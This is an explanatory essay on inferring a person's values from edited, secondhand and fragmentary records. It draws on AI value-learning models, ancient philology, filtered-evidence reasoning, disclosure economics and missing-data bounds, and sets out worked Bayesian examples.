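# Learning a person's values from edited, secondhand and fragmentary records

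## What does it mean to learn someone's values from other people's records?

Value learning, a term from artificial intelligence research, means inferring what a person values from evidence such as their conduct, choices and words, without being told in advance. LessWrong, a discussion forum on AI and rationality, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2011 against building a machine around a single fixed goal. Dewey's machine would assign a probability to each of a large pool of utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) and revise those probabilities as it saw more evidence.

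Historians, biographers and disciples were doing something similar long before that, usually with worse material. The people they want to understand are often dead, and what remains of them has come through students who took notes, editors who cut, or opponents who quoted them in order to refute them. A learner using such records has to work out what the person's words and acts reveal about their values, and also how other people have shaped the record.

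### Reasoning from evidence to values

A learner can't observe values directly, so it has to assume some link between what a person values and what they do. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person picks roughly the best option by their own standards. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when an experimenter shows two courses of action and asks which is better. More often the observer has to work out what else the person could have done. Words can also be treated as choices if the learner has a rule for translating a sentence into the conduct it asks for. The same is true of the physical traces people leave. A neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence because someone took the trouble to line them up.

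In the mathematical version, r stands for a candidate set of values and r(c) for the worth those values give to option c. The probability that the person chooses c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person, and β measures how reliably the person acts on the values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best option. Bayes' rule turns the formula round: after seeing the choice, the learner's probability for r is proportional to P(c | r) times the probability the learner gave r beforehand.

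Suppose a traveller finds a purse and returns it. One hypothesis is that the traveller cares about honesty, so that returning the purse is worth 2 and keeping it is worth 0. The other is that the traveller cares about money, with the two values swapped. A learner who starts at even odds and sets β at 1 becomes 88 per cent confident in honesty. With β at 0.25, which describes a traveller who acts on values only loosely, the learner becomes only 62 per cent confident. Both figures also depend on the list of options. If the owner was standing there with a constable, keeping the purse was never a real option. An honest traveller and a greedy one would both have returned it, so the learner can infer almost nothing from the act. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who gets an unstated set of options wrong may draw the wrong conclusion about values.

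### Why researchers prefer to watch

Most research avoids the difficulty by observing people directly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of how machines learn what to aim for, sorts methods by the evidence they take directly from people: demonstrations by experts, specified goal states, and expressed preferences between two or more stretches of behaviour. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, likewise concludes that an observer can infer the values behind a choice from the choice itself, with a sound measure of the remaining uncertainty.

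Most work on written evidence also relies mainly on texts by the people whose values are in question. *Whose Values?* (2025) reviews attempts to detect values in Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and free-response surveys. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites similar results for arguments in large collections of text. *AI and My Values* (2026) favours logs of days or months of casual conversation, in which people talk about what they did and felt, over long questionnaires in which they describe their values in the abstract.

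Researchers have good reasons for the preference. An observer who is present can note the circumstances, keep a complete log, check a guess against the next choice, and go back and ask questions. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, build their whole proposal around going back to ask. They argue that direct questions about priorities tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, so a system should look at what people do and how they justify it. But people are often unaware of their own values, and conduct alone may not reveal them, so the proposed remedy is further conversation. In their example, a citizen called Amber joins an online debate on COVID-19 rules, and a software agent that is uncertain about its estimate of her values asks her to justify a particular upvote.

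*What is ambitious value learning?* describes an extreme case of direct observation, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and can put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of the life so far, and watch what happens. The case is theoretical and serves to examine whether a person's values could be learned even then. Full observation does not settle everything. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying one genre after another. If the observer may assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn to identify her best option, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values the others.

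Unlike Amber, who can explain her upvote, a dead philosopher cannot explain a remark, so someone reading a record of it has to guess what the options were, and often what the occasion was. More fundamentally, the formula above contains a person and a choice, but the reader sees only a reporter's description of the choice. That description is itself a choice, which the reporter made for their own reasons from everything they could have written. A reader who does not account for this may be relying on better evidence of the reporter's values than of the subject's.

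### The path from a person to a reader

A modern reader who turns to Stobaeus for the ethics of the early Stoics, for example, is reading copied passages of someone else's summary. Zeno of Citium founded the school in Athens around 300 BCE. Some centuries later Arius Didymus, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxography of Ancient Philosophy* dates to the late first century CE, wrote abstracts of Stoic doctrine. In the fifth century Stobaeus, a compiler, copied parts of Arius's work into an anthology. The anthology was later abridged and damaged.

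Evidence about a person's values can become misleading before anyone writes it down. People act under constraint, fail to do what they think best, and adjust what they say to suit the company. A witness is present for only some of this, misses the point of some remarks, and remembers what seemed striking. Omissions begin at this stage, and the text usually shows no sign of them.

Editors and quoting authors deliberately omit a great deal more. According to *Marcus Antonius’ Funeral Oration for Iulius Caesar*, ancient scholars collected sayings, maxims, speeches and letters as school textbooks, choice reading or handbooks for other writers. A saying that suits a schoolroom need not be one its speaker cared much about. Paraphrase distorts views more subtly. The compiler Aëtius summarised the views of many philosophers in very short entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that when scholars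 compare his entries on Plato and Aristotle with the surviving originals, they find that the tradition has adapted, distorted and to some extent modernised the views. There is no reason to think that it represents philosophers whose books are lost more accurately.

Rearrangement can mislead even when every word is accurate. A remark that answered a question looks like a general principle once the question is removed. Modern editors also rearrange their sources in this way. Hermann Diels, the nineteenth-century German scholar who laid the foundations of the field, took entries from Aëtius' chapters, which are organized by topic, and filed them under individual thinkers. This made it easier to look up a thinker, but harder to see that Aëtius had presented each view in contrast to another.

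Records can also be invented. The Donation of Constantine purported to be a decree in which a Roman emperor handed vast powers to the pope. Pollock (2015), in *Philologia Rediviva?*, recounts how fifteenth-century Italian scholars exposed it as a forgery once they realised that language changes over time and that the document's Latin was too recent. Until then, a reader could have taken it as excellent evidence of what Constantine cared about.

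Loss has done the most damage by volume. *Fragmentary Texts and Print Culture*, a study of how scholars collect the remains of Greek literature, cites Hermann Strasburger's estimate that about 2.5 per cent of ancient Greek historical writing survives. It also reports that the Thesaurus Linguae Graecae, the largest digital library of Greek texts, has 2,309 entries from the eighth century BCE to the sixth century CE. Of these, 995, or over two-fifths, are authors of whom only fragmentary works remain. The count is provisional because scholars disagree about what qualifies as a fragment.

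### Edited, secondhand and fragmentary records

An edited record keeps many or all of the original words, but someone has cut, selected or reordered them. In tenth-century Constantinople, the emperor Constantine Porphyrogenitus had a team break up older histories and sort the excerpts under 53 topics. Someone reading these excerpts may have a historian's own sentences but very little idea of how the historian connected them.

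A secondhand record reports one person's views in another's words. Cicero drew much of *On Duties*, a Latin treatise on right conduct, from a lost work by the Stoic Panaetius, so it is a rich source for Panaetius' ethics, though all of it is in Cicero's words.

A fragmentary record is missing most of the original. The Greek historian Hellanicus wrote at length, but readers now know his work only from quotations and references in later authors.

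The categories overlap. Stobaeus' pages on the Stoics belong to all three, because Arius restated the doctrines, Stobaeus excerpted Arius, and part of the anthology is missing. A discovery can move a work from one category to another. Scholars knew the *Constitution of the Athenians*, attributed to Aristotle, only through other people's quotations until papyri with most of the text turned up in Egypt in the nineteenth century.

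### Fragment, testimony and doxography

Scholars of ancient thought use "fragment" for two things: a physical scrap, such as a torn papyrus or a broken inscription, and a passage of a lost work that a later author quotes. Unlike a scrap, a quoted passage has no visible edges. *The Delimitation of Fragments* (2011) uses Guido Schepens' term "cover-text" for the later work that contains the quotation, and stresses how hard it is to tell where the older author's words begin and end, because ancient habits of citation differed from modern ones.

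A reader who knows an author only through quotations can easily mistake the quoter's additions and interests for the author's. Athenaeus and Herodotus show how this could happen, because both texts survive. Athenaeus, who wrote a long dialogue about dinner-table learning, quotes the historian Herodotus almost word for word on Smindyrides of Sybaris, who was notorious for soft living. He then adds that a thousand cooks and fowlers travelled with Smindyrides. This detail isn't in Herodotus and probably comes from Timaeus, another historian, whom Athenaeus names in the next sentence. *Fragmentary Texts and Print Culture* points out that the context differs too. Herodotus mentions Smindyrides in a passage about an aristocratic Athenian family, while Athenaeus is listing famous lovers of luxury. If Herodotus' book had been lost, editors would very likely print the cooks among his fragments, and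 a reader might infer from Athenaeus' theme that Herodotus had a moralist's interest in extravagance.

Testimony is a later author's description, in that author's own words, of what someone said, did or believed. It isn't presented as the original wording, so readers know from the start that the words are the later author's, which makes it safer to use in one respect. In practice, close paraphrase is often hard to distinguish from loose quotation.

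Doxography, literally "tenet-writing", is ancient writing that lists or summarises the views of philosophers. In the narrow sense, it refers to compilations like that of Aëtius, which set out brief, contrasting opinions by topic, such as the size of the sun or the cause of earthquakes. In the broad sense, it also covers fuller accounts, including Cicero's dialogues and Diogenes Laertius's third-century *Lives*, which mixes biography with doctrine.

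Doxography is a weaker source for ethics than its bulk suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there were only modest lists for ethics, and never a collection on anything like the scale of those on natural philosophy. The narrow compilations also tend to give the tenet without the argument. This is a serious gap for a value learner, because justifications are the evidence that Liscio and colleagues want alongside actions. Someone who said "Pleasure is the highest good" could have meant banquets or freedom from pain, and their reasons would usually show which.

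### Stated, believed and lived values

Even a perfect record doesn't settle which kind of values it describes. Stated values are those a person expressed to some audience on some occasion. Believed values are what the person, on reflection, held to be good or worth pursuing. Lived values are the priorities shown in the person's conduct. A teacher might praise poverty to a greedy pupil, privately think moderate wealth harmless, and live in comfort. Three honest witnesses could each report one of these facts and seem to contradict one another.

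Opinions differ on which of these a learner should try to learn. Liscio and colleagues lean towards conduct, together with the person's reasons for it, because answers to abstract questions are a poor guide to how people act. A commenter named Lukas takes nearly the opposite view in the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?* He says that an observer who watched him in many situations would infer that he wants esteem, comfort and romance. He doesn't deny that he wants these things, but he identifies with his considered life goals and no more counts the other wants as his values than he does his cognitive biases. Another participant replied that considered goals are unstable, since they depend on which arguments a person happens to have heard.

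The two sides could ask Lukas about the discrepancy because he is alive. Nobody can ask a person known only through records, so a reader who merges what that person said, believed and did has no way to separate them later. A quotation, if genuine, is evidence first of what someone said. A doxographer's summary bears on what they believed, and an anecdote on what they did. Each supports conclusions about the other two only with a further assumption, such as that the person was sincere.

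Ancient and modern compilers have drawn similar, but not identical, distinctions. Diogenes Laertius several times separates a philosopher's life from his tenets. But he also puts the doctrines common to the whole Stoic school in his life of Zeno, so readers can't tell from the arrangement alone which of them Zeno himself believed. A recent edition of the early Greek philosophers by André Laks and Glenn Most sorts the material on nearly every thinker into biography, doctrine and works, and later reception. *La nouvelle bible des premiers penseurs*, a French review, singles out this scheme as the edition's main novelty. The reception heading is especially useful here because it gives readers a separate place for what later people made of a thinker.

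### What philology contributes

Pollock defines philology as "the discipline of making sense of texts", whether oral, written, printed or electronic. He traces it from Mesopotamian commentaries of about 800 BCE through the scholars of Alexandria, who noticed that copies of Homer disagreed, and the Arab scholars of the seventh century, who worked to clarify the language of the Qur'an. Philologists have rarely been able to question the author. *La edición de los primeros filósofos griegos* explains that they also have hardly any complete works by the earliest Greek philosophers, only fragments and reports. Socrates wrote nothing, so anyone who wants to know his ethics has to rely on accounts by his students and critics.

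This necessity produced a set of working habits. *Fragmentary Texts and Print Culture* follows Glenn Most's account, which lists four that still govern the collection of fragments. Scholars try to assign each piece to an author and a work. They search every source that might preserve one. They separate the original words from the surrounding context, and they work out how the sources depend on one another, which is called source criticism. These steps require judgment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns against naively treating nearly everything in a modern collection as equally reliable.

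Even after establishing that certain words are Zeno's, a scholar needs an assumption about how speech relates to values to infer what he cared about. Jeon and colleagues write down assumptions of this kind, but their model takes the observed choice as given. In Zeno's case, that choice is what he said, which philologists spend years trying to establish.

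## How should a reader weigh evidence that someone else selected?

Suppose philologists prove that a surviving sentence in praise of thrift is really Zeno's. It survives because somebody thought it worth keeping. To judge how much Zeno cared about thrift, a reader also has to ask what that person did with Zeno's other remarks. *Filtered Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Such evidence can be very misleading, but a careful reader can still learn from it.

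### Conditioning on the report

The usual advice is to treat the fact that the reporter said X as the evidence, rather than X itself. In the coin example from Yudkowsky (2007), *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, someone who hears "The 4th coinflip came up heads" should consider the possible worlds in which a speaker with a particular way of choosing what to report would say those words. These may differ from the worlds in which the fourth flip came up heads. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, a philosophy paper, traces the same point to Shafer's 1985 work, where the procedure that determines what a person might learn is called a "protocol". The person should update on having learned this proposition out of all those the protocol allowed.

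Bayes' rule can express this. Let H be a hypothesis about an author's values, E everything the author said, R the report that reached the reader, and s the reporter's selection rule. Then

P(H | R, s) ∝ P(H) × Σ P(R | E, s) × P(E | H)

where the sum runs over every E that might have existed. The last term is the probability that an author with those values would have said E. The middle term is the probability that a reporter following rule s, with E to choose from, would have produced this report. A reader who forgets about selection in effect sets the middle term to 1 whenever the report is true.

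The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, shows why it matters how evidence was selected. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The odds depend on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, and chooses at random when there are two, the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the money must be behind door 1, and the contestant should keep that door.

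Grunwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when a reasoner can safely ignore the protocol, the rule that determined what was reported. This is safe when the report would have been equally probable in every situation in which it is true, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. They show that the condition holds rather infrequently. A student meets it by writing down whatever the teacher says on Tuesdays, but not by writing down the best remarks.

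### Ten flips and ten lectures

Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those three flips.

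The same arithmetic applies to a teacher who ends each of ten lectures with advice either to live frugally or to enjoy life. An austere teacher recommends frugality two-thirds of the time, and an easy-going one a third of the time. A student passes on the advice from the fourth, sixth and ninth lectures, which was to live frugally all three times.

Perhaps the student could attend only those three lectures, and would have reported the advice whatever it was. The student is then like a speaker who fixed the three positions in advance. Each report is twice as likely from an austere teacher as from an easy-going one, so the odds that the teacher is austere are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

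Suppose the student attended all ten lectures and wrote down every piece of advice in favour of frugality, but nothing else. The reader can infer that the other seven lectures ended with advice to enjoy life. The three reported pieces still give odds of 8 to 1 for an austere teacher, but the seven omissions give odds of 128 to 1 against. The combined odds for an austere teacher are 1 to 16, a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works through these two cases for the coin. In the second case, the reader must know that there were ten lectures to count the omissions.

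A student compiling a handbook might instead want exactly three sayings on frugality and, if the teacher provided at least three, pick three at random. Every set of three lectures is then equally likely to appear in the handbook for either kind of teacher, so which lectures appear is no evidence of which kind the teacher was. The reader learns only that there were at least three sayings to choose from. An austere teacher would provide that many with probability 0.997 and an easy-going one with probability 0.701. The odds that the teacher was austere are therefore 1.42 to 1, a probability of about 0.59.

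The same method works for a hostile reporter. Suppose a critic wants to portray the teacher as a glutton. The critic quotes three recommendations of enjoyment if the ten lectures contain that many, and three pieces of frugal advice otherwise. If the critic quotes frugal advice, at most two lectures recommended enjoyment, so at least eight recommended frugality. The probability that the teacher is austere then rises to 0.99.

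All four reporters pass on the same three true statements, yet the probability a reader should assign to the conclusion ranges from 6 to 99 per cent. Davis concludes that selective reporting never misleads a Bayesian who knows the reporter's rule for choosing what to pass on, but that a mistake about the rule can mislead them badly. A reader who mistakes the student who kept only frugal advice for the one who could attend only three lectures will be 89 per cent sure of a conclusion that deserves 6 per cent. More material makes this worse because it gives a selective reporter more to choose from. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a reporter to make it look biased towards tails. A prolific author's works offer the same opportunity. Readers of ancient compilations face a harder problem because they seldom know the rule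 at all.

### Discounting a report without dismissing it

Evidence from a partisan source can still be informative. Yudkowsky warns against reasoning "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it", because a reader could dismiss any unwelcome evidence that way. The handbook compiler above was thoroughly partisan, and the right answer was still 0.59 rather than 0.5. A report is worthless only if it would have been equally likely under each hypothesis, and a reader needs grounds for believing that.

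How wary a reader should be also depends on what they already know. Someone hearing one side of a dispute for the first time should be wary, since there may be unmentioned facts on the other side. Yudkowsky argues that a reader who already knows the dispute well, and merely dislikes the latest argument, has no reason to suppose there are unmentioned facts in their favour. A scholar who has spent years reading admiring accounts of a philosopher can't dismiss a critic's true anecdote on the grounds that critics are selective.

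Readers can also be too suspicious of selected evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied cases in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe it less. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may think the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with anything better would have used it. In their model, a speaker weighs accuracy against persuasion and usually picks the statement with the best combined score. The listener then draws inferences from that choice.

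One experiment tested this with a game involving five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks' average length was above five inches, and the other if the judge decided it was below. Each contestant could reveal one stick. Participants first predicted which stick each contestant would show, then acted as judges. Of the 723 people in the final sample, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average rating moved against that contestant, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant no change. The other 238 did not expect contestants to show their strongest stick, and their average rating stayed at 50.1.

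Both groups reasoned sensibly given what they expected. A reader of records can be misled by wrong expectations about how the evidence was selected. If a disciple wrote down only mild examples of a teacher's generosity, a reader who assumes the disciple was trying to make the teacher look good will conclude that there were no better examples, when the disciple may have been recording whatever came to mind.

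A reader who gets the speaker's motives roughly right can learn a good deal even from propaganda. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated listeners who assumed that a speaker meant to inform them with listeners who allowed for bias. The trusting listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to manipulate. The wary listeners recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers whose only aim was to persuade, but they needed more evidence. That is a problem for a reader who has only a dozen surviving quotations and can't get more.

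People seem to do some of this naturally. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI systems handle persuasion, cites research in which an optimal Bayesian model best described how much people learn from an adviser with motives of their own. But it also cites work from the same year finding that speakers can exploit the inferences listeners draw about their meaning, and that listeners are not on guard against this.

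### The editor as an agent

The reporter's rule, taken as given so far, often depends on what the reporter wanted. The model of choice from Jeon and colleagues can describe this too. The full model includes a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to the outcome it would bring about, since a person judges a sentence or a gesture by its results. The Boltzmann formula for choice, given earlier, then applies with the worth of that outcome, r(ψ(c)), in place of r(c).

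Jeon and colleagues give a reason to use the Boltzmann formula. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann formula is the one that fits this fact while assuming as little else as possible.

Much of what a choice reveals about a person's values comes from the options they passed over. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but it can infer that the person doesn't want this, because they would otherwise have told it to stay still. An editor's omissions can be informative for the same reason.

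Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots, so applying their work to an editor is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. An author has left ten sayings, each about frugality or friendship, and an editor has room for three. The option set contains the 120 possible selections, and the grounding function maps each selection to the book readers would get. The author may have been mainly interested in frugality, with seven sayings on it and three on friendship, or the other way round. The editor may be indifferent between the subjects, or may value each saying on frugality at 2 and each on friendship at 0. With β at 1, the probability that all three printed sayings are about frugality in each case is as follows.

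| | Indifferent editor | Editor who favours frugality |
|---|---|---|
| Author with seven sayings on frugality | 0.292 | 0.797 |
| Author with three sayings on frugality | 0.008 | 0.197 |

A reader opens the book and finds three sayings on frugality. If all four combinations of author and editor were equally likely beforehand, the selection should leave the reader 84 per cent confident that the author was mainly interested in frugality and 77 per cent confident that the editor favours it. A reader who assumed the editor was indifferent would have been 97 per cent confident about the author, and would have attributed some of the editor's enthusiasm to the author.

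The result depends heavily on how determined the editor was. As β increases, an editor who favours frugality will almost always choose three sayings on it, whichever author wrote them. A reader who knows this learns almost nothing from the book about which of the two authors wrote it. If the same editor at β = 1 had printed three sayings on friendship, the evidence would favour the author with seven sayings on friendship by about 300 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 if the editor were indifferent.

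Historical editors are harder to model, partly because the reader has to guess what material they had. An editor who printed nothing about friendship may have worked from a notebook that was missing those pages. Other people may also have limited what an editor could choose. The scholars who excerpted histories for Constantine Porphyrogenitus worked to assigned topics, so their selections partly reflect the emperor's choice of topics.

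Another difficulty with the grounding function is that different motives can produce the same selection. An editor might keep sayings on frugality out of personal conviction, or because a schoolmaster had ordered a book for extravagant pupils. The reader therefore recovers something closer to the edition's purpose than to the editor's private values, but the purpose is usually what matters for interpreting the author.

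The kind of record may also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that when people can correct a robot, instruct it or switch it off, they have reasons for choosing one over the others. By analogy, a disciple who wrote dialogues when plain notes would have been easier presumably wanted something that notes could not provide.

### Why two opposed reporters can be better than one

Most courts rely on two partisans to present the evidence. The theory, as Yudkowsky describes it, is that each piece of evidence will suit either the prosecution or the defence, so one of them will have a motive to present it and the court will see everything. He considers two clever advocates almost as good as one curious investigator, at least when the question has only two sides.

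In the lectures example, an admirer looks for three pieces of advice in favour of frugality and finds them, which on its own makes it 59 per cent likely that the teacher is austere. A critic then looks for advice in favour of enjoyment and reports as many pieces as there are, up to three. If the critic finds only one, the reader knows that the teacher recommended frugality in the other nine lectures, and the odds that the teacher is austere rise to 256 to 1. If the critic also finds three, the two reports cancel out and the odds return to even. The critic's report is useful in both cases because the reader knows how hard the critic was looking.

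Economists have proved more general versions. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a result by Milgrom and Roberts that if the receiver can verify what senders say, and at least one sender wants the truth known whatever it is, then all of it comes out. In a related result by Shin, two adversaries with separate pieces of evidence always convey more than the receiver would learn by seeing one such piece directly.

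But competition can also keep information hidden. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well its drug works for each patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the others will buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company sells to 34 per cent of patients if both reveal and 25 per cent if neither does. If only one reveals, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival sells to 40. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. The problem disappears if the companies can also reveal the truth about each other's drugs, because each would want to expose its rival's failures.

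Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that any one sender must be able to supply, alone, as much information as all of them could together. Rival accounts of one teacher come closest to meeting it when both reporters heard the same lectures. Two schools that each describe only their own founder are more like the drug companies, so a reader should not expect their rivalry to reveal much.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models reporters who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, and who sometimes have none to give. If neither disclosing nor withholding has a cost, each reporter discloses the same evidence whether or not there is another reporter. When disclosing is costly, a reporter whose evidence is barely worth the cost still has a reason to disclose it, because the reader will treat silence as a bad sign. But if someone else is also going to report,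 the reporter expects that account to partly correct the reader's suspicion, and so has less reason to disclose. Adding a second reporter can therefore leave the reader worse off, despite the new evidence it brings, even if the two reporters have opposite aims.

The effect reverses when concealment carries a penalty, such as the risk of exposure, and each additional reporter then makes the others more forthcoming. Ancient authors could have been in either position. Copying a long book by hand was expensive, and a disciple who knew that others were writing might have left much of the material to them. A disciple whose readers had attended the same lectures risked embarrassment by omitting something they remembered. These analogies hold only for reporters who considered what their readers would believe and who else was writing, and many of the people who preserved ancient texts had more immediate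 concerns.

Adding more reporters helps less when they are all under the same pressure. Davis imagines a society in which three of nine facts suit the ruling faction, three suit its opponents and three are neutral. Anyone who reports more than one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones gets into trouble, so honest people each mention only one unwelcome fact. They may choose different ones, so all nine facts are still reported, but each unwelcome fact gets a third as much attention as each of the others. On a scale that measures how evenly people discuss the facts, complete openness scores 3.17, these cautious reporters 3.03 and outright partisans 2.58. Davis admits to having made up the assumptions, but students in the same school could easily be in this position, each honest and each leaving out most of what would embarrass the founder.

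Whatever the reporters' motives, several reports are stronger evidence than one only if each reporter has separate evidence. Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid when the signals are independent given the person's values. Reports that copy one another don't meet this condition.

### Whether anyone could do the calculation

All of this assumes that the reader can work out what a reporter would say under each hypothesis. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski (2020) argues that this can be impossible in principle, even when the reporter's rule is so simple that the reader can predict each next statement. Demski gives an informal proof sketch and labels its conclusion "Theorem(/Conjecture)". In it, a listener hears a speaker make one statement after another, and Demski argues that the listener cannot have four particular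 properties all at once.

- **A rich set of hypotheses.** Take any list of statements that a computer program could print one by one, given unlimited time. The listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** The listener distinguishes X from the speaker's claim that X, but is certain of X once the speaker claims it. The speaker may leave things out but never says anything false.
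- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program could calculate the listener's probability for any statement.

Suppose a listener has the first three. One of the listener's hypotheses must then be that the speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the speaker produces one theorem after another, the listener's confidence in this hypothesis can pass 50 per cent after a finite number of statements. From then on, the listener must think the speaker will more likely than not assert each theorem eventually. Since the speaker is honest, the listener must also consider each theorem more likely than not to be true, including those nobody has mentioned yet. By minimal consistency, the negation of a theorem must have a probability below one half.

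A program that could calculate these probabilities could therefore separate the theorems of arithmetic from the statements that contradict them, by checking whether each statement's probability is above or below one half. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so the listener's beliefs aren't computable.

Demski considers several ways to avoid the problem. It arises even if the listener only thinks perfect honesty is possible, because it reappears in what the listener would believe assuming the speaker is honest. A listener who can't conceive of perfect honesty, because every observation is slightly unreliable, does avoid it. Demski does not find this solution appealing but admits to having no strong argument against it. Demski answers the objection that real reporters don't recite theorems by saying that the example uses very little logic, and that even much simpler kinds of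 speaker can make the calculation too slow to carry out.

Much of the post is a dialogue between an orthodox Bayesian and a sceptic. The Bayesian argues that the theory describes an ideal reasoner, and that limited reasoners can still improve by getting closer to that ideal. The sceptic replies that this doesn't help without an account of how to get closer. The sceptic also wonders how far the rule about reports extends. If a listener should update on having observed X rather than on X, perhaps they should sometimes update on having observed the observation.

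Demski mentions logical induction as an alternative. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and a reasoner using it learns by noticing bets that would lose money whatever happened. The reasoner can take in X directly, without a separate statement that someone reported X, and still learn to handle the Monty Hall problem. But Demski concedes that the ordinary Bayesian approach remains compelling in practice, and that a realistic example of it failing is still needed.

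Demski notes that it is easy to run a model from causes to effects but can be very hard to infer the causes from the effects. This is a practical difficulty for someone reading an anthology. A reader who had a notebook of 100 sayings and knew the editor's tastes could easily simulate which 30 the editor would keep. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 sayings from 100, and an editor who cares how the sayings fit together judges them as a group. A reader who has only the anthology would also have to consider every notebook it could have come from.

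## What can be inferred when the selection rule is unknown?

A reader who doesn't know why an archive kept some papers and lost others can still calculate limits on what the full set would show. Suppose a register shows that a politician wrote 100 letters about religion. An archive has 40 of them, and 30 of those endorse religious toleration. Based on the archive alone, the share of all 100 letters that endorse it could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the 60 missing letters do, to 90 per cent, if all of them do.

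### Bounds without assumptions

The calculation adds what the reader has seen to what the reader hasn't:

share = 0.75 × 0.4 + m × 0.6

Here 0.75 is the share of surviving letters that endorse toleration, and m is the share among the missing letters, which could be anything from 0 to 1. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the width of the range equals the fraction of the data that is missing. A larger archive with the same rate of loss would not narrow the range. If 400 letters out of 1,000 survived and 300 of them endorsed toleration, the range would still be 30 to 90 per cent. Economists call this an identification problem, as distinct from the imprecision of a small sample, which more data would reduce.

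When little of a record survives, the range of possible values is too wide to tell us almost anything. Dominitz and Manski describe an American election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Readers are in much the same position with a historian when only 2.5 per cent of the work survives, the estimated average for Greek historical writing.

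*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the tightest possible range for an average when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Narrowing that range requires further information or assumptions. The politician's letters still rule out some claims, such as the claim that toleration was a passing enthusiasm that turned up in five letters out of 100.

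### Assumptions that narrow the range

Letters are missing at random if their chance of surviving doesn't depend on whether they endorse toleration. A flood that ruined the bottom shelf of a cupboard might qualify, provided that the owner hadn't shelved the letters by opinion, or by date if the owner's opinion changed over time. The surviving letters are then a fair guide to the rest, and the best estimate of the share endorsing toleration is 75 per cent.

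Letters are "missing not at random" if their survival depends on their contents, even among letters whose recorded details are the same. This happens if, for example, an heir burned whatever might embarrass the family. The reader then needs some idea of which letters the heir disliked, and how much. The table shows what several assumptions about this would imply.

| Assumption about the 60 missing letters | Share of all 100 endorsing toleration |
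|---|---|
| None | 30–90% |
| They endorse toleration no more often than the surviving letters | 30–75% |
| Their rate of endorsement is within 20 percentage points of the survivors' | 63–87% |
| Letters endorsing toleration were three times as likely to survive as the others | 50% |
| They are missing at random | 75% |

The extremes of the range require very strong selection. For the true share to be 30 per cent, every letter in favour of toleration must have survived, but only one in seven of the others. A reader who can show that nobody sorted the papers that thoroughly can rule out the bottom of the range without knowing exactly how the papers were selected.

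A weaker version of the missing-at-random assumption is that losses are random within each group of records, but not necessarily across groups. Suppose the politician wrote 50 letters to friends and 50 to ministers. Thirty of the letters to friends survive, and 27 of them endorse toleration. Ten of the letters to ministers survive, and three of them endorse it. If the losses are random within each group, about 45 of the letters to friends and 15 of those to ministers endorsed toleration, so the overall share is about 60 per cent, compared with 75 per cent among the surviving letters.

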